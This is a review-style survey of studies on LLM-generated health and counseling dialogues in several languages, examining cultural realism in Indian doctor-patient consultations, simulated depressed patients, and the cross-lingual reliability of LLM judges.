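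Vasselli and colleagues tested only casual conversation, and they warn against using the method for medical translation. The model paired a man with a woman in 88% of their dialogues, a tendency that persisted when they tried to correct it. Localization was less reliable in some languages. In a separate set of dialogues, the model replaced 80% of the names and other details that human adapters had changed for Indonesian readers, but only 70% of those for Swahili readers.

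People can do the rewriting instead. *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026) presents 6,000 spoken health dialogues in Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish. GPT-4o first wrote English dialogues based on World Health Organization pages, then turned each of the user's lines into an instruction describing what to say. Native speakers followed translated instructions and spoke the lines in their own words. Data collection cost about $16,000, or less than $3 per dialogue. The dialogues are requests for health information, and no clinician checked them.

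Translating dialogues and generating them directly in another language both change the wording but largely keep the order of events. In HEALTHDIAL, that order came from 20 trial chats between people and GPT-4o, and the dialogues follow it in all four languages. If patients in one country usually tell a long story before the first question, neither method would reveal it.

Qi and Inaba treat the order of events as the most valuable part of a session, and their system, CounselTraj, transfers it from Japanese to Chinese. They selected 1,006 highly rated Japanese sessions from KokoroChat, and Gemini models labeled every message with an act, such as "simple answer," "hesitation" or "open question." Gemini also condensed each session into a short Chinese dialogue. A smaller model then learned to predict the full sequence of acts from the short version. Given an existing synthetic Chinese dialogue,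 this model plans the acts of a longer session, and Gemini writes the messages.

The plans greatly raised the scores from two LLM judges. Short dialogues from the forum-based SMILE dataset averaged 1.93 out of 5, and 2.49 when Gemini simply lengthened them. With a plan from an unrelated dialogue they scored 3.56, and with their own plan 4.28. Much of the improvement therefore came from having any plan of this kind. The planning model learned the order of events from Japanese role-play, and the scores do not show whether the resulting sessions seem Chinese.

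### Writing directly in the target language

Direct generation needs no source dialogue, but it depends on how well the model writes the language. *BaatCheet* (2026) is a collection of everyday dialogues for translation research in Indian languages. Native speakers checked 344 conversations that GPT-4o mini had generated for it, looking for mismatched pronouns, overly formal phrasing and awkward mixtures of languages. They made corrections in 72% of the conversations and 37% of the turns.

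GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote the Korean dialogues in KMI, but a predictor trained on English demonstrations chose the therapist's moves. CounseLLMe used no such predictor. *Introducing CounseLLMe* (De Duro, Improta and Stella, 2025) presents 400 conversations, half in English and half in Italian, each with ten messages from a therapist and ten from a patient with mild depression. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote the English conversations. Haiku and LLaMAntino, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Italian, wrote the Italian ones. In each language, the two models took turns at both roles.

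A psychotherapist helped with the prompts. The patient had to describe symptoms vaguely and in everyday language, and could invent the event behind the depression. The therapist had to ask about emotions, sleep, appetite, interests, energy and social life. Because models tend to stop following such instructions, the software repeated them to both speakers before the eighth exchange.

De Duro and colleagues compared the conversations with 24 English therapy transcripts taken from YouTube videos. Software marked each of eight emotions as present when words associated with it appeared more often than chance would predict. The English conversations resembled the human ones in several ways. About 20% of messages expressed trust, compared with 24% in the human transcripts, and patients said "I" about as often as human patients did.

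The English-speaking simulated patients rarely showed anger, while around one in ten messages from human patients contained it in the middle part of a session. The researchers suspect that developers have trained these models to avoid a negative outlook. The prompt may also have contributed, because it specified mild depression, while the human transcripts were not limited to mild cases.

The Italian conversations differed from the English ones even when the same model wrote them. Haiku used many words of joy and anticipation when it played the therapist in English, but when it played the therapist in Italian, with a faithful translation of the same prompt, about a quarter of its messages were sad. LLaMAntino's therapists sounded angry in about one message in eight.

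When the researchers read the Italian conversations, they found that Haiku and LLaMAntino also sometimes swapped roles despite the reminder. Haiku's Italian patients used *tu* (you) more prominently than *io* (I), as a therapist might. Italian speakers usually omit both pronouns, so the counts aren't comparable with English ones, but this doesn't explain why a patient would favor "you" over "I".

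Swapping roles is a fault in any language, but the emotional differences are harder to interpret. De Duro and colleagues had no Italian therapy transcripts, so they could only compare Italian-speaking models with English-speaking people, and some of the differences may reflect how Italians talk about distress. The models are also old, and a current one would probably write better Italian. It might still write Italian patients who behave like American ones, and studying grammar or emotion words would not reveal this.

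### Indian consultations with American manners

The most detailed evidence on manners comes from general medicine. Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, compared Indian and American consultations with synthetic imitations. Companies use such imitations to develop software that writes a doctor's notes from a recording. The researchers used these sources:

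- **Real Telugu:** private recordings from outpatient clinics. Telugu is a major language of southern India.
- **Role-played Hindi:** consultations in which clinicians at the Indian company EkaCare treated colleagues who acted as patients.
- **Role-played American English:** MTS-Dialog, which health professionals wrote from clinical notes, and ACI-Bench, which medical experts acted out.
- **Synthetic:** 160 new consultations each in English, Hindi and Telugu, plus an existing English set called NoteChat.

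The researchers randomly sampled 150 conversations from each existing dataset. For the new conversations, they used short prompts that asked for a natural consultation in an Indian clinic, or in an American clinic for English. They left out rules about how Indian doctors and patients behave to see how the model would portray them without such guidance.

The researchers then measured what they call interactional cultural markers, observable habits such as who talks more. Software counted words, and GPT-5.1 labeled most of the other habits turn by turn. A directive turn is an instruction or closed question with no reason given, such as "Take this twice a day." A trailing answer starts by answering the question, then continues into something the doctor did not ask about. An interruption occurs when the doctor redirects an unfinished account without responding to it.

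Two people labeled ten conversations in each language to check the method, and they agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement between people and GPT-5.1 was 0.80 to 0.85. This figure is also labeled kappa in the paper's main text, but the appendix defines it as the percentage of matching labels, which is an easier standard.

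| Marker | Real Telugu | Synthetic Telugu | Role-played Hindi | Synthetic Hindi | Role-played American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's words per patient word | 0.79 | 2.59 | 0.89 | 2.47 | 1.95–2.06 |
| History-taking turns per treatment turn | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Directive doctor turns | 58% | 22% | 62% | 28% | 18–20% |
| Doctor interruptions | 23% | about 0 | 12% | about 0 | about 0 |
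| Trailing patient answers | 59% | 8% | 48% | 14% | 22–24% |
| Patient agrees without asking anything | 72% | 15% | 64% | 17% | 18–21% |
| Empathetic doctor turns | 3.3% | 41.2% | 4.3% | 38.2% | 18.3% |
| Patient answers with full confidence | 32.4% | 79.3% | 38.4% | 74.2% | 58.1% |

In the real Telugu consultations, patients do most of the talking but doctors direct the conversation. A doctor asks a short question, the patient gives a long answer, and the doctor cuts in to return to the point. The role-played Hindi consultations follow the same pattern in a milder form. In the American ones, doctors talk about twice as much as patients, explain their reasoning and leave more room for questions.

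The synthetic Telugu and Hindi consultations look much more like the American ones. The doctor does most of the talking, gives fewer orders and never interrupts, while the patient gives neat answers and adds nothing further. Shailya and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen more English-language and American medical conversations than Indian ones.

This explains only part of the pattern, because the synthetic consultations often go beyond the American ones. Synthetic Telugu doctors express empathy more than twice as often as the doctors in MTS-Dialog, the source of the American figure. Synthetic English-speaking doctors also talk more and show more empathy than the role-played American doctors. The model seems to write consultations in the same wordy, reassuring style in every language, and American manners are closer to that style than Indian ones.

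The figures for interruptions are especially hard to attribute to American influence, because health professionals wrote the MTS-Dialog conversations as text, and people rarely write interruptions into a script. Real American doctors may well interrupt their patients, but the researchers had no real American recordings to check.

Some of the synthetic doctors' habits may also come from the prompts. For example, synthetic doctors often announced each step of a physical examination and stated their findings, while real Indian doctors relied more on words such as "here" and "there." The prompt for whole-script generation had told the model to include a doctor who "performs and narrates" an examination where appropriate.

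### Signs of Indianness in the wrong places

The model added recognizably Indian touches, but often where they didn't belong. Synthetic doctors sometimes called patients *bhai* (brother), *behen* (sister) or *beta* (son), including patients of the wrong age or gender. Synthetic patients addressed the doctor as "sir" or an equivalent in about a third of their turns, twice as often as patients in the real Telugu and role-played Hindi consultations. They also thanked the doctor profusely and then asked whether the illness was serious, while real patients mostly just agreed.

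In the synthetic consultations in Indian languages, female patients sought reassurance more often than male patients, by 14 percentage points, and doctors showed them more empathy, by 12 points. In the real Telugu recordings, the differences between men and women were small and sometimes reversed, with male patients seeking reassurance more often. The model appears to have reproduced a stereotype of anxious women.

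Errors like these are hard to see in a single conversation, because one doctor who calls a patient "brother" sounds authentic. Researchers can find the problem only by counting how often doctors use the word and with which patients.

### Code-switching and clinical notes

Many Indian patients switch between languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which is called code-switching. In the role-played Hindi consultations, patients spoke everyday Hindi and used English words mainly for medical ideas. One said in Hindi that their head was splitting and there was "too much *pain*," using the English word for "pain."

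The synthetic patients mixed languages differently, combining English medical terms with scholarly Hindi words derived from Sanskrit that few people would use at a clinic. One described a rapid "cardiac rhythm" in formal Hindi, where an ordinary patient might mention a fluttery feeling. A synthetic Telugu patient asked whether hypertension could cause cardiac arrest. The researchers rephrased this in ordinary speech, asking whether something would happen to the heart if "BP" went up.

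Asking for code-switching did not solve this, since an instruction to mix languages does not specify which words people actually switch. In an additional test, Shailya and colleagues requested a Hindi consultation with natural code-switching but did not mention India. The patient complained of "intermittent chest tightness," with the English words written in Hindi script.

The researchers also tested grounding by requiring the model to take its medical details from a real clinical note in half of the synthetic consultations. This made the conversations more specific. Between 42% and 45% of turns dealt with the patient's history, compared with 32% to 36% without a note. Doctors also offered a little less unprompted sympathy.

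Code-switching declined when the model was given a clinical note, though the researchers give no figure for the decline. They attribute it to the note's formal, case-focused language, which makes the patient's language more formal and case-focused too. A note can supply the facts of an illness, but a doctor has already translated the patient's words into medical language. The same could happen when developers base counseling dialogues on questionnaires or case files, although the researchers did not test this.

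Using separate models for doctor and patient made the manners less realistic. The table gives averages for the synthetic Hindi and Telugu consultations.

| Method | Over-explaining doctor turns | Empathetic doctor turns | Directive doctor turns | Patient turns seeking reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with note | 20% | 28% | 38% | 14% |
| One model, no note | 23% | 30% | 37% | 17% |
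| Two models, with note | 34% | 43% | 24% | 29% |
| Two models, no note | 37% | 48% | 18% | 34% |

When separate models played the speakers, they tended to put an explanation, some sympathy and another question into a single turn, where a real doctor would have spread these over several. A single model writing the whole script seems to have been better at keeping each turn short.

### Why Telugu fared worse than Hindi

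Synthetic Telugu differed more from its human reference than synthetic Hindi did from its own on most markers. For example, trailing answers were less common than in the human reference by 51 percentage points in Telugu and 34 in Hindi. The researchers attribute this difference to models having had less Telugu text to learn from.

Part of the difference comes from the references. The Telugu reference used real conversations, while the Hindi one was role-played, which had already weakened the typical pattern. The actors playing patients gave fewer trailing answers than the real Telugu patients did, so synthetic Hindi had less of the pattern to lose. Still, synthetic Telugu looks slightly worse when compared directly with synthetic Hindi. Its doctors are less directive and more effusive, and its patients volunteer less.

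Ratings of ordinary conversation give mixed support to the idea that dialogue quality depends on how much training text a language has. *IndicTalk* (2026) is a collection of synthetic code-switched conversations in nine Indian languages. Graduate students rated ten conversations per language in the language's own script and ten in the Latin alphabet. Telugu scored 3.7 out of 5 in its own script and 3.0 in the Latin alphabet, while Hindi scored 4.0 and 4.4. But Kannada, a southern language related to Telugu, scored 4.3 in its own script, above Hindi. The amount of training text remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it. The medical study covered only two languages, and *IndicTalk*'s samples were small.

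### How far the findings reach

Because the prompts were minimal, the consultation study shows what a model does by default. A developer who described the expected manners in detail, or supplied extracts from real consultations, might get much better results. It is also unclear which model the findings describe, because the main text names Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model that wrote the consultations, but an appendix names GPT-5.1. If the appendix is right, GPT-5.1 both wrote and labeled the consultations.

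The only real recordings are in Telugu and are private, so other researchers cannot check them. A collection from one provider cannot represent India, and the study did not separate the effects of region, age, class or the doctor's specialty.

Therapy also has different standards from general medicine. Empathy in 3% of turns may be normal in a busy outpatient clinic, but it would be alarming in a counseling session, as would a therapist who interrupted a quarter of the time. These numbers should therefore not become targets for counseling dialogues. In counseling too, a model can probably write in a client's language while ignoring how people in that setting take turns, disagree or ask for help. Spanish counselors in MIDAS talked more relative to their clients than English-speaking ones did, which suggests that conversational habits also differ between languages in counseling.

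Shailya and colleagues recommend giving the model information about manners as well as medical facts. A developer could measure how often real doctors interrupt or real patients ramble at each stage of a consultation, then generate dialogues in which they do so about as often. The researchers advise against making these habits fixed rules, since not every Indian patient switches languages and not every doctor is brusque. They have not yet tried the method, and it requires real recordings, which are missing in most of the languages where developers want synthetic dialogues.

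## Changing a simulated patient's nationality and language

The easiest way to simulate a Bengali-speaking patient is to change only the nationality and language in an English patient profile. Xu and Abdullah tested whether conversations made this way still show how depressed the patient is. They concluded that much of the clinical signal disappears, but their figures suggest that most of the problem came from the language models that judged the conversations.

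### Twelve patients with known scores

The English profiles came from *TalkDep* (2025), by Wang, Perez and colleagues, which contains 12 simulated patients with fixed BDI-II scores. Three have minimal depression (scores of 5, 6 and 7), three mild (12, 13 and 15), three moderate (22, 23 and 28) and three severe (35, 38 and 40).

Three clinical psychologists designed the profile template, which covers up to four main symptoms, a life history, social circumstances and a manner of speaking. One language model used each profile to write five conversations between the patient and a therapist, and another model estimated the patient's BDI-II score from them. If the estimate differed from the intended score by five points or more, the researchers refined the prompt and tried again. Conversations that passed became examples for the final simulated patient.

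Two other psychologists then talked with all 12 patients and rated each on seven qualities from 1 to 5. The overall average was 3.92, with fluency at 4.4 and humanness at 3.6. None of the ratings was a BDI-II score, so the psychologists confirmed that the patients were plausible, but not that a patient scoring 23 seemed more depressed than one scoring 22.

Wang and colleagues tested the order of severity by showing four LLM judges the conversations of two patients at a time. The judges picked the more depressed patient in 76% to 86% of the pairs they decided. Several judges ranked the patient with a score of 38 as less depressed than patients with moderate depression.

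The profiles may cause some of the mistakes. Each main symptom has a severity from 0 to 3, so four symptoms can add up to 12. In the list that Xu and Abdullah published, the main symptoms add up to 8 for both the most depressed patient, who has a BDI-II score of 40, and a mildly depressed patient, who has a score of 13. All three moderately depressed patients have higher totals. The other 17 items on the BDI-II could make up the difference, but the conversations concentrate on the main symptoms, so even a careful judge could give an answer that doesn't match the profile.

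### What Xu and Abdullah changed

Xu and Abdullah made four versions of each profile: American and English-speaking, Chinese and Mandarin-speaking, Bangladeshi and Bengali-speaking, and Indian and Hindi-speaking. They left the rest of each profile unchanged, in English.

For example, the patient with a score of 35 is a 41-year-old woman who has lived alone since her divorce three years ago and rarely posts in her online support group. Her life is the same in the Bangladeshi version of her profile as in the American one. The profile contains English sentences describing her symptoms, such as "I cry almost every day," which a model writing her Bengali conversations can simply translate. This makes the conversations more likely to preserve the severity of her depression, but unlikely to describe it as a Bangladeshi woman might.

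GPT-4o mini produced five short sessions per patient, one about each of the four main symptoms and one about all four together, for a total of 60 sessions per language. The paper's main text describes GPT-4o mini as a therapist interviewing the simulated patient, but the prompt in the appendix gives a single model the full profile, including the BDI-II score, and asks for complete conversations. Xu and Abdullah do not describe a check like TalkDep's, in which a second model estimated the score and rejected conversations that did not match it.

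An LLM judge then received the conversations of two patients, without their profiles or scores, and decided which patient was more depressed. It could also declare a tie. Twelve patients form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs, and five judges compared all 66 in each language. Xu and Abdullah calculated three measures, which they took from TalkDep:

- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ (66 − ties) × 100%
- Same-level error rate = errors between two patients in the same severity band ÷ all errors × 100%
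- Tie distance = the difference between the two patients' BDI-II scores, averaged over all ties

A high same-level error rate is good because it means the judge mostly confused patients who were about equally depressed. Tie distance should be small, since a large one means the judge saw no difference between patients who differed a lot.

The table gives the published accuracies. The fractions, worked out from the percentages, show correct answers over decided pairs.

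| Judge | English | Mandarin | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.45% (63/66) | 86.36% (57/66) | 92.42% (61/66) | 87.88% (58/66) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.75% (60/64) | 84.85% (56/66) | 90.91% (60/66) | 83.33% (55/66) |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98.21% (55/56) | 84.62% (55/65) | 63.33% (38/60) | 67.24% (39/58) |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.39% (59/66) | 80.30% (53/66) | 71.21% (47/66) | 73.44% (47/64) |
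| Llama3-8B | 84.13% (53/63) | 75.76% (50/66) | 45.45% (25/55) | 65.38% (34/52) |

Every judge was most accurate in English. Xu and Abdullah infer that the Bengali and Hindi conversations had lost some of the clinical signals in the original profiles.

### How ties affect the scores

The highest accuracy in the table, DeepSeek-R1-8B's 98.21% in English, depends on leaving out ties. This judge rated ten of the 66 pairs as ties in English and one in Mandarin. It got 55 pairs right in each language, so its accuracy is 83.3% in both if ties count as misses. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 60 pairs right in both English and Bengali, and scored higher in English only because its two ties there were left out.

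Counting every tie as a miss is harsh, because some of these patients differ by a single point. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) gives half credit for a tie. Under that rule, DeepSeek-R1-8B would score 90.9% in English and 84.1% in Mandarin. English would remain the best language for all five judges, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 it would lead Bengali by only one pair. GPT-4o mini, which never declared a tie, got two more pairs right in English than in Bengali.

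DeepSeek-R1-8B often tied patients whose scores were far apart. The patients in its English ties differed by 8.9 points on average, while patients in the same severity band differ by at most six. The largest difference between tied patients in any language was 34 points, almost the whole range of the 12 patients.

The number of ties for Llama3-8B is uncertain. Its accuracies and error rates imply 28 ties, including 14 in Hindi and 11 in Bengali, but the paper's table of ties lists only 14 in total.

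The same-level error rates are also hard to interpret without counts. DeepSeek-R1-8B's rate of 100% in English is based on a single error. Counting the serious errors, in which a judge reversed two patients from different severity bands, is more informative. Of the 66 pairs, 12 are within a band and 54 are across bands. The next table shows how many of those 54 each judge got wrong, not counting ties.

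| Judge | English | Mandarin | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0 | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 8 | 23 | 12 |

GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never confused severity bands in any language. Most of their errors involved pairs of patients whose scores differed by one to six points. On these 12 pairs, they made between four and eight errors in each language other than English, while guessing would produce about six.

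### Whether the conversations or the judges failed

All five judges evaluated the same Bengali conversations. GPT-4o mini correctly ordered 92.42% of the pairs, while Llama3-8B correctly ordered 45.45% of those it decided, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 made six errors in Bengali, all on pairs within the same severity band. The Bengali conversations therefore still contained signs that distinguished mild, moderate and severe depression, which the three small judges often failed to detect.

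GPT-4o mini also wrote the conversations, so it may be recognizing its own way of expressing severity. However, DeepSeek-V3.2, from another developer, did nearly as well.

Mandarin and Hindi provide better evidence that the conversations themselves are weaker. Both strong judges made at least five more errors in each of these languages than in English, and poor Chinese is unlikely to explain the extra errors in Mandarin by DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model. But neither judge reversed more than three pairs from different bands in either language. Since each patient appears in 11 pairs, one poorly written patient could account for all three.

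Chance could also explain some of the difference. In TalkDep's original test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75.8% in English. In Xu and Abdullah's test, a Llama model of the same size scored 84.1% on new English conversations based on the same profiles. That eight-point gap within English is nearly as large as GPT-4o mini's nine-point drop from English to Mandarin. The studies did not use identical procedures, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much scores vary.

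Even a perfect score would not prove that severity stayed the same when the language changed, because the judges compared only patients who spoke the same language. If every Hindi-speaking patient seemed half as depressed as intended, their order would stay the same and a good judge would still get every pair right. Detecting such a shift would require estimating each patient's BDI-II score or comparing patients across languages.

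Xu and Abdullah acknowledge that no clinician or native speaker checked the conversations and that they did no significance tests. They also say that their design can't fully separate the effects of weak conversations from those of weak judges, and that it can't separate language from nationality because each language was paired with only one country.

All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and three are small models, so their scores are poor evidence of how well a current model would judge depression in Bengali or Hindi.

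### How people describe depression in different cultures

A simulated patient should describe symptoms as real patients from the same culture do, as well as convey the right severity. Clinical studies have often found that people in East Asia describe depression through bodily (somatic) symptoms such as fatigue or pain, while people in Western countries put more emphasis on sadness or loss of interest. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and cites a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with somatic symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. The usual explanation is stigma, since a person can seek help for exhaustion without admitting to a mental illness.

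The pattern does not hold for every individual. Sakai and colleagues note that it varies with the assessment method, such as an interview or a questionnaire, and that it may not hold for less typical bodily symptoms. Most of the studies compare one Eastern country with one Western country, so they provide little evidence about differences between, say, China and Japan.

This research makes severity harder to use as a test. A simulated Chinese patient who talks mainly about tiredness and poor sleep may accurately portray severe depression. But an LLM judge that looks for sadness could rate this patient as less depressed than one who cries, so a realistic conversation would fail the test.

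Sakai and colleagues tested whether models' symptom choices match the clinical pattern. They told five models to act as a person with depression from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia. Each model chose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14 (five somatic and nine psychological). One prompt named only the country. The other also told the model to think about which symptoms people from that culture would express. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of model, number of symptoms and prompt 100 times per country.

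They measured cultural alignment as the difference between two proportions:

alignment = somatic share of symptoms chosen for Eastern patients − somatic share for Western patients

With English prompts, only three of the 30 settings clearly gave a positive result, which is the result that matches the clinical studies. The largest difference came from GPT-4o when it chose a single symptom and was told to consider culture. It chose a somatic symptom 73% of the time for Eastern patients and 38% for Western ones. When models chose three or five symptoms, the patient's country made little difference.

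The researchers then wrote the Eastern patients' prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. Alignment rose in 15 of the 30 settings, and the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.90). It rose in all six settings for a small DeepSeek model and fell in all six for GPT-4o. With local-language prompts, the symptoms the models chose for Eastern and Western patients differed more, but often not in the direction that clinicians have observed.

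The models mostly chose the same few symptoms for every country. On a scale where 1 means a model chose a symptom every time, fatigue scored 0.62 with English prompts, depressed mood 0.59 and loss of interest 0.39. Fatigue and depressed mood were also the top two with local-language prompts, at 0.64 and 0.60. When Sakai and colleagues removed the country from the prompt, the models' choices closely resembled those for both Eastern and Western patients. The models seem to represent depression in one standard way, much as the synthetic medical consultations had the same conversational style in every language.

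Suicidal thoughts were almost absent, scoring 0.00 in English and 0.06 in the local languages. The researchers suspect that safety training discourages models from choosing this symptom. A model that chooses the symptoms itself might therefore leave out one of the most important signs of severe depression.

Xu and Abdullah suggest that changing their patients' nationality may have altered how the patients expressed symptoms. But the profiles already specified the main symptoms and supplied sentences for them, which left little room for cultural differences. Judging by the results from Sakai and colleagues, the model would probably have given the Chinese and American patients much the same symptoms even if it had been free to choose. Their test involved choosing from a list, though, and a model might show more cultural knowledge in a full conversation.

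Language can also change a model's standards when it evaluates someone else. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B equivalent material in English and Chinese. Both models scored higher on measures of stigma toward mental illness in Chinese. They also found that the language could affect how models detected stigma and classified depression severity.

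### How consistent LLM judges are across languages

Studies outside mental health have tested judges on the same material in several languages, which removes most of the uncertainty about the text. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) asked five models to judge correct answers to questions, translations, summaries and other texts in a total of 25 languages. They treated a model's verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. Agreement between languages was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. (Fleiss' kappa is read like Cohen's but can handle more than two raters.) When Llama 3.3 checked mathematical answers, its verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002.

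Those figures exaggerate the problem in some tasks. All the answers were correct, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them, and kappa becomes very low when one verdict dominates. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers in one question-answering test. Its verdicts in any two languages must have matched about 96% of the time, yet its kappa was only 0.14. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement has the opposite flaw, making judges look too consistent when one answer is much more common than the others. Researchers therefore need to report both kappa and raw agreement.

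Yin avoided this difficulty by using 419 pairs of answers in which one was objectively better. GPT-4.1 mini translated the pairs into Chinese, with instructions to preserve every mistake. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared the answers in both languages. All four were most accurate in English, and their accuracy was 2.7 to 6 percentage points lower in Chinese. They changed their verdict in 11% to 14% of comparisons. The judges could therefore account for part of the drop that Xu and Abdullah found in Mandarin, even if the Chinese conversations were as clear as the English ones.

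When Yin's judges compared an English answer with its own Chinese translation, they usually declared a tie, and when they did choose one, it was more often the Chinese version. They were therefore not simply biased toward English text.

The choice of judge can affect scores more than the language does. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages, mostly for texts written by people. The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the language for 4.3% and the prompt style for 1.2%. For summaries, the judge accounted for 43.8% and the language for 3.2%.

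Translation looked like an exception only because of one dataset, whose machine translations were better in some languages than in others. Language explained 32.5% of the variation with that dataset and 3.0% without it. Real differences in the quality of the text had looked like an effect of language on the judges. Xu and Abdullah may have made the reverse mistake, by treating an effect of language on the judges as a real difference in quality.

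Giving a judge its instructions in the language of the text is not a reliable fix. In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, this raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32, and averaging across the judges would have hidden both effects.

Using several judges may help more. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that the average score from three LLM judges correlated with the average from three people at 0.80 in the languages with the most resources and 0.78 in those with the fewest. This is good evidence that judges do not have to be worse in languages with fewer resources. However, grammar and translation are easier to check than the severity of depression. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree* also found especially weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity, so averaging their scores may not be enough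 there.

Fu and Liu also tried a majority vote among three open models. The vote was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but it wasn't always more consistent than the best. In yes-or-no verdicts on question answering, for example, the vote had a kappa of 0.32, while Qwen2.5 alone had 0.36.

Researchers often don't test whether an LLM judge works in a given language by comparing its ratings with people's. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual research, reviewed 33 papers. Twenty-three compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English. Eight made neither this comparison nor a consistency check, and three of those eight judged text in languages with few resources. The survey also cites evidence that models agree less with human raters in Bengali, one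 of the languages in Xu and Abdullah's study.

An LLM judge that performs well in English may still be unsuitable for clinical work. *PatientAct* (2026), an English-language study of simulated therapy clients, found LLM judges inadequate for ratings that require clinical judgment. *PSI-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges' ratings of simulated patients moved in the opposite direction from experts' ratings.

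### An experiment that could separate generator from judge

The closest existing design comes from customer support. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with the same settings, and had GPT-5 mini score them. They reasoned that if the models' ranking changed with the language, the judge was probably unreliable.

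They report that the models' grammar rankings stayed stable across languages, while correlations between their coherence rankings were near zero. Their table of average coherence scores doesn't support the claim about coherence, because the six models appear in almost the same order in all three languages. The evidence that rankings change with language is stronger for another task, in which the judge inferred a dialogue's original settings from its text. In Estonian, the judge recovered more settings from GPT-4.1 mini's dialogues than from Llama 3.3's, but in Finnish it recovered fewer.

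Even that result does not separate the judge's effect from differences in the dialogues themselves, as Chung and Freienthal partly concede. A model given the same settings may still write a better dialogue in Estonian than in Finnish.

Human translation would separate the two. For Bengali, researchers could generate one set of conversations in English and another in Bengali from the same profiles. Professional translators would then translate each set into the other language, and the same LLM judge would read all four versions.

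| Conversations written in | Judge reads English | Judge reads Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original | Human translation |
| Bengali | Human translation | Original |

Llama3-8B ordered 53 pairs correctly in English and 25 in Bengali. If it also scored about 25 on Bengali translations of the English conversations, the judge would be the cause of the gap, because the content would be the same. If it scored well on those translations but poorly on English translations of the Bengali conversations, the generator would be the cause, because the text would lack clear signs of severity even in the judge's best language.

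Translators could distort this comparison by making a patient sound more or less distressed. Clinicians who speak each version's language should therefore estimate its BDI-II score without knowing the intended score or which version is the original. Each clinician should see only one version of a patient. Their estimates would also show whether all the patients in one language seem less depressed than intended, which can't be learned from a ranking.

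The clinicians' scores would also provide a standard for the LLM judges. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) distinguishes whether a judge ranks responses in the same order as clinicians, whether it gives them similar scores, and whether it is more lenient or more severe overall. A judge could get the ranking right and still rate every patient as less depressed than clinicians do.

Several other changes would make the results easier to interpret:

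- At least two models should write the conversations, and neither should act as a judge.
- Each model should write several sets per profile, to show how much scores vary when the language stays the same.
- Judges should see each pair in both orders, since the order can affect their choice.
- The researchers should decide in advance how to count ties, and their statistical tests should allow for the same patient appearing in many pairs.

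The profiles could separate nationality from language by including Bengali speakers from both India and Bangladesh, and Indian patients who speak Bengali, Hindi or English. A difference between the two groups of Bengali speakers would reflect the stated nationality, and a difference among the Indian patients would reflect the language.

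## How emotion changes and how speakers respond to each other

A simulated patient may seem as depressed as its profile specifies and still recover too quickly, or for reasons unrelated to the counselor's replies. Two research groups have compared how emotion changes in synthetic counseling dialogues and in conversations between people. One counted emotional words in CBT sessions from public videos. The other estimated clients' distress in every message of ten datasets, then tested whether a counselor's reply helps predict how the client feels next.

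### Emotional words in CBT sessions

In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released RealCBT, a dataset of 76 CBT sessions transcribed from YouTube and Vimeo and averaging 16 minutes each. Of these, 58 dealt with anxiety, self-esteem or relationships, and the researchers compared them with ten separate samples of 58 dialogues on the same problems from CACTUS, a synthetic CBT dataset.

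They scored the words with a dictionary that rates thousands of English terms from −1 to 1 on three dimensions:

- **Valence:** how pleasant the word is.
- **Arousal:** how excited or agitated it is, as opposed to calm.
- **Dominance:** how much it suggests being in control.

Software averaged the word scores in a ten-word window, then moved the window forward one word and averaged again. Suppose a client says, "I lay awake and counted everything I had neglected since March." The first window covers the first ten words, and the second drops "I" and adds "March." If only "awake" and "neglected" have scores, with invented valences of 0.1 and −0.7, both windows average −0.3. Once the window moves past "awake," the average falls to −0.7.

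These averages form a curve for each speaker. From each curve, the researchers calculated the mean, the variability (standard deviation), how quickly the speaker moved away from their usual level, and how quickly they returned to it. The method is easy to repeat, but it ignores grammar, so "I'm not happy" counts as pleasant.

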